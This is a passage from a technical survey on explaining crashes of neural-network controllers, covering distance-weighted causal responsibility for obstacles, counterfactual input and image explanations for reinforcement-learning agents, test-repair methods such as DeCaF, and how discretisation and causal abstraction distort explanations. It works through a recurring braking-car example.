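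All these searches classify a scene after one simulation, which works only if the simulator gives the same result each time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses tests that can pass on one run and fail on the next.

### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

In their paper on continuous inputs, where the analyst can also move obstacles, Yaacov and colleagues score each obstacle by how far the scene has to change to avoid the crash. The analyst chooses a distance d between scenes. A set of variables N is then a distance-weighted actual cause if it meets three conditions:

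- **DAC1.** The variables had their recorded values and the crash happened.
- **DAC2.** Changing N alone to some new values changes the outcome.
- **DAC3.** No subset of N can change the outcome with a smaller d.

A variable's responsibility is 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest distance between the recorded scene and the new scene across all causes that contain the variable. If no cause contains the variable, its responsibility is 0.

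Suppose the barrier on the braking car's road has to move 2 m sideways to clear the car's path. Its responsibility is then 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. If moving the van 0.5 m would reveal the sign, the van's responsibility is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The two are no longer tied under the new measure, but the van ranks first even though the barrier alone is still the sufficient explanation.

As printed, DAC3 lets the analyst add an irrelevant obstacle to a cause without moving it. The distance stays the same, so no subset gives a smaller distance, and the irrelevant obstacle receives the same score as the relevant one. A small correction would fix this: requiring every variable in N to change. The paper's algorithm already scores only the obstacles it has moved.

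Yaacov and colleagues also describe the binary measure as the special case in which d counts the changed variables. This is correct for the order of the scores but not for their values. An obstacle whose removal alone prevents the crash has a binary score of 1, but setting d = 1 gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

To estimate the new scores, the algorithm makes m random changes to the scene, some of which move several obstacles at once. It simulates the changed scenes in order of their distance from the original. If the outcome changes, and the moved obstacles don't include a whole set already recorded as a cause, the algorithm records the moved obstacles as a cause and raises each one's score to 1/(1 + d) if its current score is lower. The rest of the search is the same as before, with obstacles returning to their original positions.

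### An example with five tied obstacles

Yaacov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a crash whose only sufficient explanation is obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents it, so all five have a binary score of 1. With 200 samples and ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the new measure separates them:

| Obstacle | Binary score | Distance-weighted score | Corresponding distance | In the explanation |
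|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 | no |

Obstacles 0 and 5 have the same role as the van. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are enough to cause the crash, yet removing obstacle 0 from the full scene prevents it. Some other obstacle must therefore keep the car safe when obstacle 0 is absent, as the sign does when the van is absent. In this scene, the obstacles outside the explanation had to move further than those inside it, so the new ranking correctly puts obstacles 7, 8 and 9 first. The definition does not guarantee a correct ranking, as the van example shows.

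In this example, the new scores save at most 26 runs in the search, but estimating them takes 200. With the binary scores, the search might need 37 runs, 5 to put back all the tied obstacles and 32 to simulate their subsets. With the new scores, it needs 3 runs to put back obstacles 7, 8 and 9 and at most 8 to simulate their subsets, provided the crash recurs once those three are in place.

### Results in two simulators

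Yaacov and colleagues compared the two measures on 15 types of track. Twelve were in LiteRacer, where each of three shapes came in short or long and narrow or wide versions, and three were in MetaDrive. For each type they generated 100 crashes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 10 to 14, and used only crashes in which the car had observed every obstacle. They estimated the scores from 50 or 100 samples.

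With Euclidean distance, the new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer simulations than the binary one, often far fewer. Guided search also generally needed fewer simulations than exhaustive search, partly because the exhaustive search again covered every subset (16,384 runs for 14 obstacles) instead of stopping early.

They also tested how well each ranking finds all the explanations of a crash. They went down the ranking one obstacle at a time and recorded the share of explanations completed so far. The area under this curve is larger when the ranking places the obstacles of many explanations near the top. On a short, narrow, winding LiteRacer track with 12 obstacles, the area was 0.10 with the binary measure and 0.45 with the new one.

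The new measure scored higher than the binary one in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle number. The exception was MetaDrive's straight track with 10 obstacles, where both scored 0.41. Some gains were small, such as 0.32 to 0.33 on MetaDrive's mixed track and 0.18 to 0.20 on one LiteRacer track, both with 10 obstacles. The binary measure uses no distance, yet its score on MetaDrive's curved track with 14 obstacles is 0.21 in the Euclidean results and 0.16 in the results for another distance. If this difference comes from repeating the random sampling, gains of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

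A random order would have been a useful baseline here too. For explanations with k obstacles, it gives an average area of about 1/(k + 1), or 0.25 when k is 3. All the binary scores in LiteRacer were below 0.25, so either these crashes had explanations with more than three obstacles, or the binary ranking was worse than a random order. Most of the new scores were above 0.25, so the improvement is probably real, but part of it may be due to how bad the binary ranking was.

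### When one crash has several explanations

The standard search stops after finding one explanation, which the engineer may mistake for the only one. If she receives only obstacles 3, 5 and 6, for example, she may wrongly conclude that obstacle 3 was essential. The same problem arises with image classifiers. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) argue in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* that giving only one explanation severely limits what users learn about a classifier, and they present a tool that looks for several.

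Several explanations can be equally small, so returning the smallest doesn't always single one out. Responsibility scores can also tie, because the binary score depends only on the size of the smallest necessary set that contains an obstacle, not on how many such sets there are. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example that carries over to obstacles. Suppose the only minimal sets of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. All three obstacles score 1/2, although obstacle 3 belongs to both sets.

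If adding obstacles never prevents this crash, obstacle 3 alone is enough to cause it, because both ways of preventing the crash require removing it. Obstacles 1 and 2 together are also enough. A score that counted the sets containing each obstacle would rank obstacle 3 first, and the search would find the one-obstacle explanation immediately. With the binary score, the search finds that explanation immediately only by chance.

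An engineer who needs every explanation can keep searching after finding the first one. But to be sure that none is missing, she generally has to account for every subset, which is the work the ranking was meant to avoid.

### Choosing the distance

The distance-weighted scores depend on how the analyst measures a change. Changing metres to centimetres throughout alters every score but not the ranking, while scaling the two directions differently can alter both. In Yaacov and colleagues' model, the coordinates across and along the track both run from 0 to 1. If distance were measured in these coordinates on a track 5 m wide and 100 m long, a sideways move of 1 m would count as 0.2 and a forward move of 1 m as only 0.01.

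The effect of the random moves also depends on the units. The paper adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. If that noise uses the same 0-to-1 scale, even an obstacle in the middle of the track would stay on the track only about 15% of the time, so most moves would in effect remove the obstacle.

Yaacov and colleagues repeated the experiments with Chamfer distance, which matches each obstacle in one scene to the nearest obstacle in the other and averages the gaps in both directions. If two identical obstacles swap places, the Chamfer distance is zero because the scene looks the same, while the Euclidean distance counts both moves. The advantage over the binary measure was largely the same, so the result doesn't depend on one particular distance. The exception was MetaDrive's straight track with 10 obstacles, where the binary measure was slightly ahead, at 0.41 to 0.40.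 The experiments don't show which distance an engineer should choose. Neither distance accounts for whether a change is practical, even though a parked van may be easy to move half a metre and a concrete barrier may be impossible to move.

### Whether the explanation helps an engineer

The experiments on sufficient explanations measure the number of simulations, the size of the explanation and the quality of the ranking. These measures don't show whether the explanation helps an engineer find or repair a fault sooner, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Parnin and Orso, which found that tools for ranking suspicious code often fall short in practice and don't always reduce repair time. Those tools rank code rather than obstacles, but a list of obstacles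 leaves more work for the engineer, who still has to discover what the controller did wrong when it met those obstacles.

Researchers could directly measure whether these explanations help engineers identify faults. They could train controllers with known faults, give some engineers only the recorded crash and others the recording with its explanation, and compare how often each group identifies the fault.

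The papers also recommend using sufficient explanations to generate new failures, but they don't report what share of the new scenes ends in a crash. Researchers could measure this in a simulator without involving any engineers. In the braking car example, the share would depend on which objects the analyst adds to the scene. For example, if she keeps the barrier and puts the sign back without the van, the car stops in time.

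## Finding the smallest change of input that would have changed the outcome

An engineer who wants to examine only the controller can leave the scene unchanged and look for an input counterfactual, which is the input that differs least from the real one among those that would have changed the outcome.

### A different action or a different outcome

The result can be the controller's next action or the outcome of the whole run. For the action, let z be the real reading at one step and g the controller's rule. The analyst looks for the reading z′ that

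minimises dist(z, z′) subject to g(z′) ≠ g(z).

For the outcome, she can't simply edit the recorded readings, because a changed action alters every later reading. She instead adds an error e(t) to whatever the sensor reports at step t of the new run, and looks for the errors that

minimise size(e) subject to the new run satisfying the safety property.

Evaluating the network once is enough to check whether a candidate input changes the action, but checking whether it changes the outcome requires simulating the rest of the run.

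In the braking example, a reading 0.8 m too short at step 25 makes the car brake and stop in time. At step 10, the reading has to be 21.8 m too short to make the car brake, and it still hits the barrier. No other false reading at step 10 would prevent the crash either, because the controller can only brake or coast.

The smallest sensor error, at any step, that would have prevented this collision is 0.8 m. Smaller errors can't make the controller brake before step 26, and from then on they can only make it brake less. A sensor that always read 0.8 m short would also have prevented the collision. If size means the largest single error, this constant error is the same size as one false reading of 0.8 m at step 25. If size means the sum of all errors, the single false reading is much smaller, because the miscalibrated sensor has already given 26 false readings by step 25.

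The analyst also has to decide whether the changed reading is false or true. If the sensor had falsely read 24.0 m at step 25, when the car was 24.8 m from the barrier, the car would have braked and stopped in time. If the car had started at 59.0 m instead of 59.8 m, the same reading would have been true. The car would still have braked at step 25, but with only 24.0 m to stop, it would have hit the barrier at 2 m/s.

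### What makes a counterfactual useful

Researchers commonly judge counterfactuals by four criteria. A counterfactual is valid if it produces the desired result, which in most studies means a different action. It is close if the change is small, sparse if only a few parts of the input change, and plausible if the new input could occur.

A plausible input may still be one that the agent could not have reached. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car that crashes into another vehicle. The car would have avoided the crash in either adjacent lane, and a picture of it in either lane looks reasonable. But another vehicle occupied the left lane, so the car could only have moved to the right. *ACTER* therefore replaces the agent's past actions instead of its input. *RACCER* (2023) still changes the input but looks for states that the agent can reach.

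Gajcin and Dusparic add two criteria that also suit changes of input. A counterfactual should still work if chance events turn out differently, and it should change recent events rather than distant ones, as people tend to do when they imagine alternatives. (Their printed formula for recency gives every change the same weight, so it only counts changes. A factor for the position of each change seems to be missing.)

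### Following the gradient

If the controller's output varies smoothly with its input, the analyst can use the gradient to find a nearby input with the wanted action a′. A common method minimises

λ (g(z′) − a′)² + dist(z, z′),

where the number λ sets how much the action matters compared with the distance.

The braking car's controller has no useful gradient because its output jumps at 24 m. Suppose a smoother controller applies 20% of full braking at 24.8 m and increases this steadily to 100% at 24.0 m. With λ = 0.5, the best solution leaves the reading at 24.8 m. With λ = 5, it shortens the reading by 0.7 m, which produces 90% braking, and with λ = 50, it shortens the reading by 0.79 m, which produces 99%. The search always stops short of full braking, so the analyst has to raise λ until the action is close enough.

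This works with a handful of inputs but not with images, where the gradient usually leads to tiny changes in many pixels that look like noise. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, avoid the problem by searching in a smaller space:

1. Train a network, the teacher, to act on the last four images of the scene.
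2. Train a small second network, the student, to copy the teacher's choices from a short list of numbers, such as the positions and velocities of the vehicles. For driving, the list has 24 numbers.
3. Use the student's gradient to find the smallest change to this list that gives the wanted action.
4. Turn the changed list back into images and check that the teacher now chooses the same new action.

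They tested three agents, each trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm (DQN, A2C and PPO), on a simulated highway, a roundabout and the video game Pong. On the highway, the students earned 92% to 102% of their teachers' rewards. In Pong, they earned 29% to 109%, depending on how they were trained. Two networks can earn equal rewards while making different decisions, so the check in step 4 is essential.

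On the highway, the teacher confirmed 87% to 97% of the counterfactuals, depending on the agent. Lowering λ made the changes smaller but far less reliable. For the PPO agent on the highway, the share of valid counterfactuals fell from 97% at λ = 0.99 to 84% at λ = 0.5 and 22% at λ = 0.1.

Changing vehicle positions instead of pixels guarantees that every vehicle looks like a vehicle, but it does not guarantee plausible results, as Samadi and colleagues claim it does. The quantity they minimise contains only the action and the distance, so it does not prevent vehicles from overlapping or leaving the road. An analyst would have to add these limits.

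The most useful part of their work for failure analysis compares the points at which the three agents switch actions. They express each counterfactual as a time to collision, the time until impact if no vehicle changes speed. The A2C agent changed lanes only when the time to collision with the vehicle ahead was very short, while the DQN agent kept a larger margin. The same calculation shows that the braking car's controller brakes too late. It switches to braking at 24.0 m, which is 1.71 seconds from impact at 14 m/s, but the car has to start braking at least 1.75 seconds before impact.

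They also fitted a decision tree to the counterfactuals to summarise an agent's behaviour as rules, but the two rules they print contradict each other. Under the first, the PPO agent moves right if the times to collision on the left, ahead and on the right are below 7.34, 5.96 and 9.64 respectively. Under the second, it moves left if those times are below 10.48, 4.23 and 3.5. Times of 5, 4 and 3 satisfy both rules. Rules extracted this way need checking against the network.

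### Editing the image

Other methods change the image itself, using a generative network trained on images of the scene. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) compress a game image into a short code, shift the code to make another action more probable, and generate a new image from it. In their Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots in the original image, but moves right when one enemy is removed. They state that they don't try to explain the long-term effects of an agent's decisions.

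*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as image translation. A network can learn to turn scenes in which the agent accelerates into scenes in which it brakes, just as it can learn to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras.

When Samadi's group ran both methods, the generated images often broke the rules of the scene, with vehicles beside the road or two paddles for one player in Pong. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, responded by telling the generator where to make changes. They use a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the agent's decision. During training, the generator incurs a penalty if

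- the agent doesn't choose the wanted action in the new images;
- a second network can distinguish the new images from real ones;
- translating the new images back doesn't restore the originals;
- it changes pixels that the saliency map marks as unimportant;
- it wrongly predicts the saliency map of the new images.

The table shows the share of counterfactuals that produced the desired action, as a range across the three agents. Olson's method produced no usable result on the roundabout, and Samadi's group tried the student-network method in only three of the five environments.

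| Environment | Olson and colleagues | *GANterfactual-RL* | Student network (2023) | SAFE-RL (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 81–100% | 74–78% | 87–97% | 99–100% |
| Roundabout | none | 28–82% | 61–87% | 60–100% |
| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 76–92% | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | not tested | 46–57% |
| Ms Pacman | 76–100% | 25–41% | not tested | 39–43% |

SAFE-RL did very well in highway driving and Pong, but about half or more of its counterfactuals failed to change the action in Space Invaders and Ms Pacman. Samadi and colleagues found that Olson's method achieved the highest validity in those two games by repeatedly generating the same few scenes. These scenes change the action but are not close to the original, so validity alone is a poor measure of an explanation.

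In a test on the highway with the DQN agent but without the two saliency penalties, 77% of the counterfactuals were valid and 78% of the pixels changed. Penalising changes to unimportant pixels reduced the changed pixels to 55% but raised validity only to 81%. Adding the prediction of the new saliency map raised validity to 100%, with 58% of the pixels changed.

A change to more than half of an image's pixels is hardly sparse, although many of the differences may be too faint to see. The student-network method changed less than 2% of the pixels in the highway images. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because redrawing a scene from a list leaves the background untouched, and a vehicle that moves several metres may cover only a small part of the image. Counting how many of the 24 numbers changed would test more fairly whether the explanation is simple.

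SAFE-RL also depends on the saliency map being right. If the map misses the vehicle that mattered, the penalty makes the generator less likely to change that vehicle. Olson and colleagues cite evidence that some saliency methods produce the same map even after the network's weights are randomised, and that such maps can lead people to wrong conclusions about an agent.

### Explanations and adversarial examples

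An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people would barely notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong output. Searching for one is almost the same as searching for an input counterfactual. If the braking car's threshold were 25 m, it would brake at 24.8 m and stop in time. An attacker could then cause the crash by making that reading 0.3 m too long, just as making it 0.8 m too short prevents the crash under the real threshold.

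An attacker wants the change to the input to go unnoticed, while an engineer wants one she can see and connect to something in the world. A search that only minimises pixel distance tends to produce what the attacker wants.

Some published counterfactuals may be closer to adversarial examples than to explanations. On the roundabout, *GANterfactual-RL* changed every pixel, but the average change for the DQN agent was only 0.014, compared with 0.892 for SAFE-RL. It still produced the wanted action in 82% of cases. Unless the two averages are on different scales, this looks more like noise than a moved vehicle, though the printed examples also show vehicles fading or appearing off the road.

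Sensitivity to noise can cause a crash. If a network fails on one camera image but acts correctly on nearly identical images of the same scene, the correct counterfactual is an almost invisible change to the image. Replacing it with a counterfactual in which a vehicle has moved would mislead the engineer. She can check for this sensitivity by running the network on several slightly different images from the moment of the failure.

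### Inputs that depend on one another

Many controllers receive inputs that depend on one another. The driving agents above receive four consecutive images, so a vehicle's speed can be inferred from its positions. Suppose the braking car's controller received the current distance, the previous distance and the speed. At step 25, these are 24.8 m, 26.2 m and 14 m/s, which are consistent because a car at 14 m/s covers 1.4 m in a tenth of a second.

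If a search raises the speed to 16 m/s and leaves the distances alone, the new input describes a car that travels at 16 m/s but has covered only 1.4 m, which is impossible. Training probably never included such an input, so the network's response to it is poor evidence of what the network would do at 16 m/s. The false reading of 24.0 m has the same defect, since it follows a reading of 26.2 m and implies a speed of 22 m/s. The car could not have moved that far, although a sensor error could produce that reading.

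Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use a causal model of the inputs, so that changing one variable also changes those that depend on it. All variables are 0 or 1, and the network's output is a number that has to fall below a threshold τ for the prediction to change. They look for actual causes under Halpern's 2015 definition, starting with single variables and then trying larger sets:

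1. Work out which inputs the network could receive if the candidate variables change and any of the others stay at their actual values.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over all these inputs.
3. If the lower bound is at least τ, reject the candidate, because the prediction can't change.
4. If the upper bound is below τ, accept it, because the prediction always changes.
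5. Otherwise, calculate tighter bounds. If these don't settle the question either, fix more variables, divide the inputs into smaller groups and repeat.

The bounds come from neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output for a set of inputs at once. These bounds let the method find every minimal cause up to a chosen size without running the network on each input.

For the braking car, let V be 1 if the car is fast, S be 1 if the speedometer shows a high speed, and G be 1 if the last two distances are far apart. Both S and G follow from V, so setting V to 0 changes both inputs and describes a slower car, while setting only S to 0 describes a broken speedometer. A search that treats S and G as independent can't distinguish between these two explanations.

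The causal model still allows some impossible inputs. Halpern's definition lets the analyst hold G at its actual value, 1, while setting V to 0. The network then receives a low speed and a large gap between distances, as if the speedometer were broken, although the reported cause is that the car was fast. An analyst should therefore check which variables the method held fixed before treating a cause as a possible state of the world.

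Strobel and colleagues tested the method on a model of a security protocol, with a network that predicts a risk score. They report that it did better in most cases than exhaustive search and integer linear programming, which soon became too slow, and a heuristic search, which often missed some causes. They call the experiments preliminary and give no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The network doesn't control a machine, and to use the method on a controller, an analyst would first have to reduce its distances and speeds to yes/no variables.

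### Changing a test until the whole run passes

*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a method that looks for changes that alter the outcome. DeCaF changes the signals a tester feeds into a simulated machine, such as the driver's use of the throttle and brake, not the readings the controller receives. It describes each signal by a few values, each held for a fixed part of the run.

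DeCaF first generates passing and failing tests and trains a simple model to predict test results. It then proposes changes to a failing test using one of three methods: random changes, a genetic algorithm that combines and varies promising candidates, or a search for the nearest known passing test. The simulator runs every proposal, so a wrong prediction can waste time but can't make a failing test count as repaired. Finally, DeCaF summarises the successful changes as a rule that engineers can read.

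In the DeCaF example, an automatic transmission's engine exceeds 4,750 revolutions per minute within 10 seconds. To prevent this, DeCaF lowers the throttle in the first 7 seconds, increases the brake between about 17 and 33 seconds, and lowers the throttle again from about 36 seconds. If the limit applies only to the first 10 seconds, as the description suggests, the last two changes come too late to affect the result, which means a valid counterfactual can include changes that don't help explain the violation.

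Ghazal and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took the successful repairs, undid the changes to one input signal at a time, and ran the simulator again. If the failure returned, the changes to that signal were necessary. They also generated new tests that satisfied the inferred rule and recorded how many passed. The study covered 402 failing tests on an automatic transmission, an adaptive cruise control and a line of five cars following one another. The table shows averages over the three systems for four of the six versions they tried. M5 and random forest are the models that predict a test's result.

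| Source of the changes | Failing tests repaired | Repairs in which the changes were necessary | New tests under the rule that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest passing test, M5 | 82% | 55% | 71% |
| Genetic algorithm, random forest | 70% | 72% | 69% |
| Random changes, M5 | 55% | 86% | 89% |
| Random changes, random forest | 46% | 89% | 89% |

The version that repaired the most tests gave the poorest explanations. It often replaced the failing test with a quite different one, and on the transmission and the cruise control its repairs changed every value of every signal. On the line of cars, the changes were necessary in only 13% of its repairs. The averages exaggerate its lead because they weight the three systems equally. Across all 402 tests, it repaired about 78% and the genetic algorithm about 73%.

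The necessity scores are probably too high as well. On the cruise control, every version scored 100%, even with random changes. One would expect this if the model had only one input signal, because undoing all changes to that signal restores the failing test.

Ghazal and colleagues describe the rules as conditions that guarantee correct behaviour, but between 11% and 31% of the new tests in the table failed. The braking car shows how such a rule can go wrong. If it starts at 13.8 m/s instead of 14 m/s, it stops 0.1 m short of the barrier. An engineer would be wrong to conclude from this that the car is safe at 13.8 m/s or less, because at 13.6 m/s its readings skip the last safe point for braking and it hits the barrier at about 0.6 m/s.

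Engineers can also ask how much they can change a failing test without preventing the failure. In *Analyzing Neighborhoods of Falsifying Traces in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Diwakaran, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi (2017) look for a range for each input such that at least 99% of tests whose inputs all fall within these ranges fail. An input with a wide range matters little to the failure, while one with a narrow range may matter a lot. For the braking car, the ranges would be any starting distance and any speed above 13.86 m/s, because at those speeds the car needs more than 24 m to stop. This shows that the speed matters and the starting distance doesn't, which a single counterfactual can't show.

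The method accepts a set of ranges only if 1,300 random tests within it all lead to failure. If only 99% of the possible tests in the ranges led to failure, all 1,300 would do so about twice in a million attempts.

They also show why changing one input at a time is misleading. In one failure of an automatic transmission, they described the throttle by seven values. When they varied each value separately, only the fifth seemed to matter, and the other six could take any value. When they varied all seven together, the second, third, fifth and sixth each had to stay close to their original values for the failure to persist. The original test exceeded the limits by enough that the failure persisted when any one of the other six values changed, but not when several changed at once.

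Their largest example is a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. For a failure in which blood sugar rose above 350 mg/dl, they found 107 of the 111 inputs could take any permitted value. The other four were the times of two meals, the carbohydrates in the first meal, and the ratio used to calculate the insulin dose. The printed range for the carbohydrates is 230 to 231 g, but the permitted range is 50 to 150 g, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The time of the second meal could vary by 95 of its permitted 120 minutes, which suggests it mattered less than the other three.

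A narrow range does not prove that an input was important, because several sets of ranges can fit the same failure, and a solver may narrow one input where it could have narrowed another. Neither this study nor DeCaF describes its controllers as neural networks, but both methods need only a simulator, so engineers could apply them unchanged to a neural controller.

### Whether counterfactuals help people find a flawed controller

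Validity and sparsity are useful only if they help someone understand the controller, and researchers have tested this mainly with games. Olson and colleagues asked people without machine learning expertise to identify a flawed agent. Participants who saw generated counterfactual images did better than those who saw no explanation and those who saw the most similar real game image in which the agent took a different action. Of these tests, this one is the closest to failure analysis, although participants had to recognise that an agent was flawed, not explain a particular failure.

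In the user study in *GANterfactual-RL*, counterfactuals helped people understand which strategies different agents followed but didn't help them choose the right agent for a given task. Participants were also dissatisfied with the explanations, even though they had learned from them. Similarly, an engineer could learn when a controller brakes and still not know whether its braking is safe, because that also depends on the car's stopping distance.

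Gajcin and Dusparic ran a user study on a highway driving task to test whether people diagnose and correct failures better with advice that the agent could have followed. They compared their alternative action sequences with explanations that offer no such advice. The benefit was uncertain because earlier research outside reinforcement learning had found that counterfactuals might increase people's false confidence. A convincing explanation of the wrong cause could do real harm in an accident investigation, so a study should measure people's confidence as well as their accuracy.

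Samadi and colleagues did not run a user study for SAFE-RL. They argue that it should help people because earlier studies found counterfactuals helpful and SAFE-RL produces sparser, more realistic ones. But participants in the *GANterfactual-RL* study also learned from the images produced by Olson's older method. People may therefore benefit from quite imperfect counterfactuals, and better scores on the usual criteria may not lead to better understanding.

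## How abstraction and discretisation distort an explanation, and how to check

A search for causes usually needs a simpler version of the system. To make one, the analyst may divide distances into cells and time into steps, or merge similar states. The search then finds what caused the failure in the simplified version, which may differ from what caused it in the real system.

### Cells that keep the crash but change its cause

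Lu and colleagues replace a network with a table of cells and accept the table once the controller rebuilt from it gets the same verdict on the safety property as the original. The braking car shows that this test provides little information about the cause. Suppose the cells start at the barrier and each takes the real controller's output at its centre. The last column gives the entry nearest the barrier whose change prevents the collision, since changing one further away can also prevent it.

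| Cell width | Distance at which braking begins | Result | Cause found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 m | hits at 6.5 m/s | coasting at 20 to 30 m |
| 5 m | 25 m | stops 0.3 m short | none |
| 2.5 m | 25 m | stops 0.3 m short | none |
| 1.25 m | 23.75 m | hits at 3.0 m/s | coasting at 23.75 to 25 m |
| 0.625 m | 23.75 m | hits at 3.0 m/s | coasting at 24.375 to 25 m |
| Real controller | 24 m | hits at 3.0 m/s | coasting at 24.8 m |

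With 10 m cells, the cell from 20 to 30 m has its centre at 25 m, where the real controller coasts. The table therefore coasts down to 20 m, and the car's first reading below that is 19.2 m. The car still hits the barrier, so the table passes the verdict test. But the search attributes the crash to coasting between 20 and 24 m, where the real controller brakes.

The simplification also changes which single decisions caused the collision. In the real run, braking at any one of steps 11 to 25 would have prevented it. In the 10 m version, preventing it would take at least four extra steps of braking, because after one step the car still needs 23.12 m to stop and the table doesn't brake steadily until 20 m. Coasting at 24.8 m is therefore a but-for cause only in the real run, although both versions end in a collision.

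Refinement doesn't help steadily either. If an analyst halves her 10 m cells, the table no longer reproduces the collision, and halving them again changes nothing. The largest possible error in the threshold is half a cell, so it shrinks with the cells, but the actual error depends on where the cell borders fall. In the table above, the actual error is 4 m, then 1 m twice, then 0.25 m twice.

In this example, the car would have stopped if the threshold had been 24.8 m or more. An error of less than 0.8 m therefore can't change the verdict, and any cells narrower than 1.6 m will reproduce the collision. For a real network, the analyst seldom knows this margin. The convergence proof of Lu and colleagues doesn't supply it either, because it defines the gap between two controllers as their largest difference in output at any input. For a controller that either brakes or coasts, that difference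 is full braking whenever no cell border falls exactly on the threshold, however small the cells are.

### Time steps

Dividing time into steps has a similar effect. When the controller makes a decision every 0.1 s, early braking at steps 0 to 10 fails because the car's readings skip the range from 23.12 to 24 m. If the controller reacted continuously, it would start its main braking at exactly 24 m and stop 0.88 m short of the barrier.

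| Controller decides | Length of early braking | Where early braking prevents the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 0.1 s | anywhere from 59.8 to 24.8 m |
| Every 0.05 s | 0.1 s | anywhere from 59.8 to 24.8 m |
| Every 0.1 s | 0.1 s | from 44.4 to 24.8 m |
| Every 0.2 s | 0.2 s | at every decision except those at 40.2 and 37.4 m |

The last two rows show nearly opposite results. With decisions every 0.1 s, early braking fails at long distances but works at 40.2 and 37.4 m. With decisions every 0.2 s, it works at long distances but fails at those two points, even though the car brakes for twice as long. For braking that lasts 0.1 s, the effect disappears once the controller decides more often than about every 0.065 s, because the car then can't cross the safe range between two readings.

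Some of this effect is real. If the real controller decides every 0.1 s, steps 0 to 10 aren't but-for causes, and a model with continuous reactions would wrongly include them. The error arises when the model's decision interval differs from the controller's, for instance because the log kept only every second decision. An analyst should therefore keep the controller's decision interval separate from the time step the simulator uses to calculate motion.

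Some methods avoid a time step. In *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*, Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber treat a delay as an event that can be a cause, and let it take any real value. In their example, two components must never be in a critical section at the same time, and each stays there for exactly three time units. The first enters at time 1 and the second at time 2. The second component's delay is a cause, because if that component had waited until the first left at time 4, there would have been no violation. The first component's delay is also a cause, because the first could have waited for the second to leave.

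There are infinitely many possible delays, so the method can't try them one by one. Instead, it builds a timed automaton, a model with discrete states and clocks, that follows the recorded run except at the suspected events, where it allows any action or delay. A model checker then determines whether any run of this automaton, combined with the rules of the system, avoids the violation. For the braking car, the suspected event would be coasting for 2.6 s, and the answer would be that braking after 2.52 s or less would have prevented the collision. A grid of 0.1 s steps would round that limit down to 2.5 s.

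Treating time exactly can make the analysis slow. On a two-component version of Fischer's protocol, a standard benchmark for real-time systems, computing all the actual causes took 10 seconds for a run with 12 events and 1,499 seconds for one with 20. The method also can't be applied directly to the car, because a timed automaton's clocks all advance at the same constant rate, whereas a braking car's distance depends on the square of the time. An analyst would first have to approximate the car's motion, which brings back the problem of cells.

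### Merged states

A merged state stands for several real ones, so an intervention on it can have several outcomes. Suppose the analyst merges all distances from 20 to 30 m into one cell and asks what would have happened if the car had started full braking there at 14 m/s. The car stops in time from 29 m but hits the barrier from 21 m, so the question has no single answer unless she specifies the distance. A model that gives a single answer anyway is using one distance for the whole cell, in this case its centre at 25 m.

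Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the general form of this problem. An analyst shouldn't replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Whether the outcomes differ can depend on which other variables she intends to change.

Suppose she replaces the car's distance and speed with its spare distance, which is the distance to the barrier minus the distance the car needs to stop. The car has 10 m to spare at 34.5 m and 14 m/s, and also at 33.12 m and 13.6 m/s, so these two states are merged. If the car brakes fully at once, it stops 10 m short from either state, so spare distance is enough to predict the outcome. If the controller instead follows its own rule, the car hits the barrier at 3.1 m/s from the first state but stops 0.48 m short of it from the second, so spare distance is not enough to predict whether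 it crashes.

### When an intervention carries over

The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. It compares a detailed, low-level causal model M_L with a simpler, high-level one M_H. A function τ turns each state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level one, for instance by replacing a distance with its cell. Beckers and Halpern start from a definition by Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), which requires two routes to end in the same place. On one route, the analyst intervenes in the detailed model, lets it run and simplifies the result. On the other, she simplifies the intervention first and then runs the simple model. Without probabilities, the requirement is

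τ(M_L(u, X ← x)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(X ← x)).

Here M_L(u, X ← x) is the state that results in context u when the analyst sets X to x, τ_U translates the context, and ω translates the intervention.

Under the older definition, the analyst could choose ω separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern show that this is too permissive, because a convenient choice can make significantly different models count as equivalent. In their version, τ determines ω. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the rule: X ← x corresponds to Y ← y if τ maps the set of all low-level states in which X = x to exactly the set of high-level states in which Y = y. If no Y = y meets this condition, the low-level intervention has no high-level counterpart, and the theory's guarantees do not apply to it.

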